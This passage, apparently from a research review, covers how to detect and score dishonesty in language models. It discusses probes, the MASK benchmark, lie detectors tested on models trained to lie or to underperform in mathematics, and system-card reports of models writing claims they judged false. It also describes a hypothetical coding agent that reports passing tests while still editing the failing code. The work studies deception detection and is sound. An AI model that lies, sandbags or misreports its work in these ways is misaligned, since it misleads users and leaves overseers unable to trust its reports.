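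| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The outputs on CREAK were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought better prompts would probably have changed the results. If a model's answers don't distinguish true claims from false ones, a confident wrong answer is poor evidence that the model is concealing something.

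The gain from averaging the probe and the output is evidence against treating the probe as the model's real opinion and the output as a distorted version of it, since a distorted version would have added nothing. Part of the probe's advantage came from training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

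No published study appears to have sorted estimator disagreements in current models into the same categories, but more recent studies have repeated parts of the comparison. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, one to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90%. The hidden states therefore contained both answers, and calling the right option the model's knowledge is an interpretation that the data don't require.

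Villuri and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3 4B correctly judged 95.0% of the logical conclusions they tested, compared with 93.2% for the model's answers. The probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the model got wrong. By these figures, when the probe and the answer disagreed, the answer was right in more than a third of cases.

### Which of two conflicting signals is the belief?

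Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Alleging strategic deception is a stronger accusation than alleging a lie, and it requires claims about a model's goals as well as its beliefs.

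Like interpretationists, some researchers attribute beliefs to a system to the extent that this predicts its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog walks past a closed cupboard, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. But we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

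Conversation makes the problem worse because the model's only actions are statements. If it asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, there is no obvious way to tell which statement expresses its belief. A probe adds another signal, but the evaluator still needs a reason to prefer it to the model's statements. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. For example, a coding agent might report that all its tests pass while it keeps editing the code that fails them.

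They describe three ways in which researchers can mislabel a response as strategic deception:

- **The behaviour may be a reflex.** A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only have learned to respond to the name.
- **The model may be playing a role.** In one test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene from a story, including a description of its own posture.
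- **The prompt may change the belief.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, the researchers found it very hard to make it drop the claim. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, which is some evidence that the first prompt did more than start a role-play.

In another of their examples, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a bioweapon, and demands a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it did so to disrupt the user's plan. A detector that compared the letter with the model's knowledge would report a lie, but a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

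Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer the model's *default belief* if the ordinary assistant gives it consistently when it has no incentive to lie, which they check with five samples at temperature 1. They count anything that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even when the model is playing a flat-earther, because users see the same falsehood either way. This makes the labels clear, but a detector can succeed on their test without distinguishing lying from role-play.

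### Lie detectors on models with verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build the missing examples. They are researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they distinguish three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- **Behavioural evidence** comes from what the model writes or does, for example if it states the belief in its reasoning or relies on it in another task.
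- **Internal evidence** comes from the hidden states. Cooney and colleagues think that it is hard to get enough of this that is reliable.
- **Instillation evidence** comes from how the model acquired the belief, for example from its training or from a fact in the prompt.

They consider none of these sufficient on its own. They reviewed seven families of open-weight models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some earlier results on lie detectors may therefore be based on responses wrongly labeled as lies.

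For their own test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models based on the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. One kind believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then tells the user it has no such information.

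The researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the belief. But they had also trained the models on such reasoning, so the models could have learned to write it without holding the belief. To check, they used new tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The Qwen 3.6 versions relied on the trained gender in 78% of these tasks, and the Qwen 3.5 versions in 60%. Models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

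The table gives the *balanced accuracy* of four detectors. This is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest statements cleared, and chance is 0.5. The first column of figures is for models whose prompt told or encouraged them to lie.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
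| Token probabilities of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning and the answer, scored 0.82 on trained lies. In a test of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at catching prompted lies in more capable models. This trend gives little reassurance about trained lies, because the three detectors in the table failed to catch them in fairly capable models.

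The probe trained on instructions failed partly because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary text. It still ranked trained lies and honest statements better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75. For the "did you lie?" probe, the training itself seems to matter, because the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, produced the same behaviour about the user's gender.

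The fourth detector's success is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They selected examples in which the model's belief was visible in its reasoning, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. Any test set has a similar problem, because anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie in some way. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that somebody could verify, and the others may be harder to find.

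The best detector without access to the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies by one large model, GLM 5.1. Even this would be too low to conclude from a single flagged statement that a model lied. A detector with that score could catch 83% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest statements. If 100 of 20,000 statements were lies, it would flag 83 lies and 199 honest statements.

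### Four invented cases

In each of these cases, an evaluator suspects that a model has misled a user. The probe's score estimates how likely the statement is to be true or, in the deadline case, how likely 31 May is to be the right date.

| Statement | Probe | Token probability | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | 0.45 | 0.95 | None |
| "Yes, the kettle passed its safety test." | 0.03 | 0.97 | A report in the prompt says it failed |
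| "I'm 95% sure the deadline is 31 May." | 0.42 | 0.41 | 8 of 20 samples give 31 May |
| "Yes, the heater passed its safety test." | 0.96 | 0.97 | A report in the prompt says it failed |

In the bridge example, the probe's score of 0.45 is below the 0.5 cutoff, so the probe classifies the statement as false. But if the probe is calibrated, 45 of every 100 such statements are true, so the score could show at most that the model was unsure. Liu and colleagues would call this confabulation if the date is wrong. The token probability may be high only because the model had already written the date in its reasoning. A probe retrained on different questions might also give 0.60.

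The evaluator could ask for the date in 20 new conversations that give the model no reason to mislead anyone. If the dates vary, the model was guessing. If 19 of the 20 answers are 1932, the model has a stable answer and the probe is the more doubtful signal. Dishonesty is a serious possibility only if the model nearly always gives another date, such as 1934, and said 1932 in a conversation where it had something to gain.

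The confident contradiction in the kettle case may not be a lie, though it is the case people most readily call one. The probe may be reacting to the word "failed" in the prompt, the model may say "yes" to almost any question, or the prompt may have been a request for an advertisement.

A first check is to change only "failed" to "passed" in the report. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) says that a hidden state encodes an answer only if the probe's reading reverses between the two versions and control directions stay at chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses pairs that differ only by one inserted error, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting which problems are hard.

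The same pair of reports can reveal a bias towards "yes". A token probability of 0.97 means that the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by about 3.5. If the difference rises to 8 when the report says "passed", the output responds to the test result, and the model may just need too much evidence before it says "no". Villuri and colleagues call this miscalibration. They use "concealment", which doesn't imply intent, for cases where a probe can separate right from wrong answers but the difference between the output scores can't. A model with a bias towards "yes" would also approve failed products that nobody was trying to sell.

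The evidence for a lie would be strong if the model said "failed" in 20 neutral conversations and "passed" only when its instructions rewarded sales. It would be stronger if the model, acting as a purchasing agent, declined to order the same kettle because of the report. The model's statements, its action and its incentive would then all be consistent with a lie, and the evaluator would hardly need the probe.

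In the deadline example, the probe, the token probability and the samples all give the answer a probability near 0.4, and only the stated confidence is higher. The model may have overstated its confidence to persuade the user. But many models give a number above 90 whatever the question, as they did in most replies in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues. Such a number misleads the user without expressing any belief about this deadline. The samples could also have split because paper and online forms have separate deadlines.

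To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could ask the model to state its confidence in a specified form on 200 other questions. If the stated confidence stays near 95 whether or not the samples agree, the scale is uninformative. If the model usually states about 50 when 40% of its samples agree, but 95 when the user is deciding whether to pay for its advice, it is probably exaggerating on purpose. The comparison should use the same questions with and without the payment, because questions about paid advice might differ in other ways.

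In the heater case, the probe and the output agree, so the model would pass a test that looks only for disagreement. The model may have misread the report, or another part of the prompt may have convinced it that the report was out of date. In either case, it was wrong but not lying. Or the probe may have learned from ordinary helpful conversations to detect the expected answer, like Jayabahu's ally-trained probe.

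The evaluator could show the model the same report in a new conversation, without the sales instructions, and ask for the result. If the model again answers that the heater passed, it has probably misread the report. If it answers that the heater failed, the evaluator should retrain the probe on conversations where the true answer and the expected answer differ. A drop in the probe's score from 0.96 to 0.05 would show that the original agreement came from the probe's training. The evaluator would then need to run the same tests of incentives and actions as for the kettle.

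## How should an honesty evaluation score conflicting estimates?

Evaluators have to establish what a model believes before they can judge whether its statement was honest. If they choose an estimator after seeing the results, they can pick whichever one supports the verdict they expected. The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), for example, measures the belief separately.

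### How MASK fixes a model's belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt. A second language model, the judge, extracts the answer that the response gives to the proposition. This is the statement $S$.
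2. Without the pressure, the model answers a plain question about the proposition three times. For yes/no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they are the belief $B$.
3. A program compares the results. The model lied if $S\neq B$, and it was inaccurate if $B$ differs from the true answer.

The test for lying does not depend on the true answer. A model that consistently names Sydney as Australia's capital, even under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. If the same model names Canberra to please a user, it has lied, even though the statement is true.

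Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires intent to make someone believe the statement. They don't test for intent, but try to write situations that imply it. They avoid prompts that claim new evidence, because these might change the model's belief. When a prompt supplies the relevant fact, they skip the belief questions.

MASK therefore relies on one estimator, which is closest to sampling consistency. It doesn't use probes, token probabilities or stated confidence. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic verdicts in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier responses had been honest, and its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases scored as honest or lying.

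### Items without a stable belief

If a model's neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and don't count the item as a lie. They don't count evasive responses to the pressure prompt as lies either. But the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies among all items, including these, so a model can score well by having few stable beliefs.

| Model | Lies | Clearly honest | Neither | Honesty score | Lies among items with a verdict |
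|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |

The smallest of these models, all from 2024 or early 2025, has the best honesty score. But it lied more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the items that the pipeline classified as either honest or lying.

How these items are treated also affects the measured relationship between training computation and honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. When Ren and colleagues left out the items without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. They also tried a stricter score, which counts an item as a lie if the model lies in any of ten runs of the pressure prompt. This raised GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5%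 to 63.0%. When they made both changes, the correlation disappeared.

Consistency checks don't remove all the noise. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question 90% of the time, with or without pressure. Three answers to the neutral question will all match in 73% of cases. In about 10% of those cases, the statement under pressure will differ from them by chance and be scored as a lie. Evaluators could measure this error by asking the neutral question once more and scoring the reply as if it were the statement under pressure, since any "lies" found that way couldn't be due to pressure.

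### A formal definition of honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty in terms of probabilities instead of repeated answers. They study how developers might train a model to report what it believes about things that the developers can't observe. Let $Y$ be the quantity that a question asks about, $o$ what the model observes before it answers, and $\mathcal{M}^A$ the model's own picture of the world. The answer $y$ is honest if and only if, for every possible value $\hat y$,

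$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\geq\;\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)$$

An honest answer is the model's best guess, while a truthful answer matches the actual value of $Y$. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful.

The definition has two consequences for scoring. First, evaluators have to compare each possible answer with the others. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first is the honest answer, but a test that flags every statement with a probability below 0.5 as dishonest would flag it. Semantic entropy alone isn't enough for this comparison, because it doesn't identify the most likely answer.

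Second, a model can be honest in this sense without expressing its uncertainty. If it gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, "The sun is shining" is an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models usually assert facts in ordinary sentences. They point out that a question can also be a request for the model's credence or an expected value, which would require a different definition of honesty.

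The definition assumes that the model has a single set of probabilities. If token probability and stated confidence reflect different constructs, an answer could be honest under one and dishonest under the other. The formula doesn't specify which one is $\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}$.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct during training. A model might learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept, which differ from honest answers only where the evaluators would be wrong. Tests have a similar limitation. MASK uses propositions that people can verify, so it can't show whether a model is equally honest about things nobody can check.

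### What Anthropic's system cards measure

A system card is a developer's description of a model and of how the developer tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives an honesty rate, which is the share of 904 public MASK prompts on which the model did not contradict its own elicited belief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses the same measure. Both cards score factual questions separately, as correct, incorrect or unanswered.

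Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since April's Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake, when a system prompt steered it to do so. Anthropic reports that the model identified such claims as false in its written reasoning but wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

That reasoning is useful evidence about what the model believed, because it comes from the same conversation as the statement. It doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since the model could have regarded the text as a draft it had been asked to write. The result supports the narrower claim that Mythos 5.1 more often wrote things it rejected in neutral conditions.

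The July card also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. MASK isn't designed to detect this. It scores an item as "no belief" if the model's neutral answers vary, and as honest if they match the statement.

Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activations with a tool that translates them into short plain-language descriptions. A Claude-based investigator searched for places where these descriptions conflicted with the model's reasoning or contained something the model had not expressed. It repeatedly found "fabrication awareness", where the model made up facts and the descriptions referred to them as fabrications. The investigator mostly read transcripts from an early version of the model that other monitoring had already flagged, so its findings are leads for further investigation, not an estimate of how often the model is dishonest.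 Neither card's honesty rate uses these findings, probes, token probabilities or stated confidence.

### One hundred assertions and three estimators

Suppose a model makes 100 yes/no assertions under pressure. An evaluator then asks the model the same questions in neutral conversations and estimates its belief with three estimators: the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", a hidden-state probe, and ten sampled answers, each given after some written reasoning. An estimator *contradicts* an assertion if it gives the assertion a probability below 0.5.

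In this invented example, token probability contradicts 20 assertions, the probe 12 and sampling 15. Token probability and the probe overlap on 8 assertions, token probability and sampling on 9, and the probe and sampling on 6. All three contradict those last 6.

| Estimators that contradict the assertion | Assertions |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Token probability only | 9 |
| Probe only | 4 |
| Sampling only | 6 |
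| Token probability and probe | 2 |
| Token probability and sampling | 3 |
| Probe and sampling | 0 |
| All three | 6 |

The dishonesty rate is 6% if all three estimators must contradict an assertion, 11% if two must, and 30% if one is enough. A larger sample of assertions wouldn't remove these differences, because with 100 assertions the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest rates, roughly 3% to 12% and 22% to 40%, already don't overlap.

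The rule can also change which model looks more honest. A second model with rates of 8%, 10% and 20% would look less honest than the first when all three estimators must agree, but more honest under the other two rules.

All three estimators contradict the same assertion in six of 100 cases. If they were unrelated, this would happen less than once on average. They therefore have something in common, which could be either the model's belief or a source of error.

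### Five scoring rules

Counting votes is only one way to handle the conflict. The table applies five other rules to the same 100 assertions.

| Rule | Dishonesty rate | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Name one reference estimator in advance | 20%, 12% or 15% | The chosen estimator measures what the claim is about |
| Score only items where all three agree | 6 of 76, or 8% | One construct, with disagreements unrelated to honesty |
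| Average the estimates | 6% to 30%, depending on the scores | One construct, measured on the same scale with separate errors |
| Fit a latent variable | About 10% with two classes | One construct that accounts for all the agreement |
| Report a range | 6% to 30% | Nothing about the number of constructs |

**A reference estimator** makes the result reproducible, and it works whether there is one construct or several, as long as evaluators claim only what the estimator measures. MASK follows this rule. But any systematic error in the estimator is then counted as a finding about honesty. For example, if the probe reacts to answers that break a formatting instruction, some of its 12 contradictions may be about formatting. Evaluators also have to choose the estimator before they see the results, since otherwise they could report whichever of 12% or 20% they preferred.

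**Scoring only the agreements** drops 24 assertions, which are unlikely to be typical and may include most of the questions on which the model was unsure. If there are several constructs, these could also be the most informative cases, because the estimators would disagree when a model's output differs from what it computes internally. The remaining verdicts can still be wrong, since all three estimators can make the same mistake.

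**Averaging** can hide a conflict. Scores of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.04 average 0.66, and so do three scores of 0.66. The first set might point to a faulty probe or a concealed belief, while the second suggests moderate confidence. In the example, the average must be below 0.5 for the 6 assertions that all three estimators contradict, and at least 0.5 for the 70 that none contradicts. For the other 24, it could be in either range. Averaging also gives extra weight to whatever token probability and sampling share, since they make up two of the three scores.

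**A latent variable** improves on the average by giving more weight to estimators that agree better with the rest. Smolin and Wilder's belief $z$ is a latent variable, and it predicted the strongest models' replies well. But the method captures whatever the estimators have in common, which may be how hard the question looks. If there are two constructs, a model with one variable will mostly follow the construct that more of the estimators measure.

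**A range** shows the conflict most openly, but it is easy to misread as an interval that contains the true rate. The true rate could be above the range if all three estimators miss a trained lie, or below it if all six unanimous contradictions have innocent causes. Adding a fourth estimator can widen the range but can't narrow it, so adding poor estimators can make the model's honesty look more uncertain.

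### Why latent class models need independent errors

Statisticians can use a *latent class model* to estimate how common a disease is from several imperfect tests when no perfect test exists. The same method seems well suited to estimating how often a language model lies, since evaluators rarely know for certain which statements were dishonest. It assumes that every assertion belongs to one of two hidden classes, honest or dishonest.

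Let $\pi$ be the share of dishonest assertions, $a_i$ the probability that estimator $i$ contradicts a dishonest assertion, and $b_i$ the probability that it contradicts an honest one. Write $x_i=1$ if it contradicts the assertion and $x_i=0$ if it doesn't. For three estimators, the model is

$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\pi\prod_{i=1}^{3}a_i^{x_i}(1-a_i)^{1-x_i}+(1-\pi)\prod_{i=1}^{3}b_i^{x_i}(1-b_i)^{1-x_i}$$

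The products are correct only if the estimators' errors are independent within each class. Among honest assertions, for example, one estimator's mistake must not make another's more likely. This assumption lets the model work without ground-truth labels, because agreement beyond chance can then come only from the difference between the classes.

Suppose 10% of assertions are dishonest, and each estimator contradicts 80% of the dishonest assertions and 10% of the honest ones. If two estimators make independent errors and both contradict an assertion, the probability that it was dishonest is

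$$\frac{0.1\times0.8^2}{0.1\times0.8^2+0.9\times0.1^2}\approx0.88$$

If the second estimator always repeats the first, its vote adds no information, and the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. A latent class model would assume the first case, so its estimate would be far too confident in the second.

Estimators that draw on the same output distribution are closer to the second case than the first. Token probability and sampling both depend on how the model responds to the neutral question. If the model misreads that question, the token probabilities and most of the samples will favour the wrong answer, and both estimates will conflict with an honest assertion for the same reason. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy can have the same error.

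Fitting the model to the 100 invented assertions gives a dishonesty rate of about 10% and implies that token probability contradicted every dishonest assertion. To match the counts exactly, token probability would have to contradict 106% of them. An impossible value can indicate that the errors aren't independent, but with only 100 assertions it could also arise by chance.

As with the one-factor model, three estimators are too few to test for shared errors, because they provide seven independent proportions for seven unknowns ($\pi$, three values of $a_i$ and three of $b_i$). A fourth would provide 15 proportions for nine unknowns, which makes a test possible. It would help most if it came from a different source, such as the model's bets, because another score based on the same samples would mostly repeat their errors.

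The classes also come without labels. The statistical model might separate about 10 assertions that the estimators tend to contradict from 90 that they don't, but the smaller group could come from questions that the language model misread in the neutral conversation. To identify the dishonest group, evaluators would need some assertions whose honesty they had established in another way. Models trained to lie could supply them, but Cooney and colleagues' detectors caught prompted lies much better than lies from models trained to lie, so error rates from one kind of lie may not apply to another.

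### Match the estimator to the claim

Much of the difficulty comes from using "dishonest" for several different claims. An evaluator who starts with a narrower claim can usually tell which measurement it requires.

| Claim about the model | Reference measurement | What doesn't establish it |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicted its own neutral answer | Repeated answers in neutral conversations | A low probe score |
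| It asserted what it would bet against | Bets for and against the statement, offered in neutral conversations | Refusing to bet |
| It hid its uncertainty | Its stated confidence on the same question, with and without the incentive | A high number that it gives to every question |
| Its hidden states contained evidence against the statement | A probe tested on cases where the true answer and the expected answer differ | Low token probability |

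For the second claim, the evaluator could offer even-odds bets for and against the model's statement, and require that the model accept the bet against it and refuse the bet for it. The refusal alone isn't enough, since some models are reluctant to bet on anything.

The third claim calls for the same comparison as the deadline example. But when the model asserts something flatly, without giving a number, the evaluator also has to decide in advance how much confidence such a statement conveys.

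The fourth claim is about information in the model, not about what it believes.

A reporting procedure could then have five steps:

1. Before running the test, write down the claim, the reference measurement and the threshold.
2. Repeat the reference measurement and discard failed readings, such as default values that the software inserted.
3. Sort every assertion into *contradicted*, *consistent* or *unresolved*. Count evasive responses separately, because they don't assert anything.
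4. Report the other estimators next to the reference, with a table of how often each combination contradicts the assertions, and don't let them change the verdicts.
5. Give the rate twice, once with the unresolved items counted as consistent and once with them counted as contradicted.

Suppose the claim about the 100 assertions is that the model contradicted its own neutral answers, so sampling is the reference. The first batch of samples contradicts 15 assertions. In a second batch, 5 of those contradictions don't recur, and 10 assertions that had looked consistent are contradicted. The evaluator would report 10 assertions as contradicted, 75 as consistent and 15 as unresolved, with a contradiction rate between 10% and 25%. The 15 unresolved assertions stay in the published data under that label so that other researchers can retest them with better measurements.
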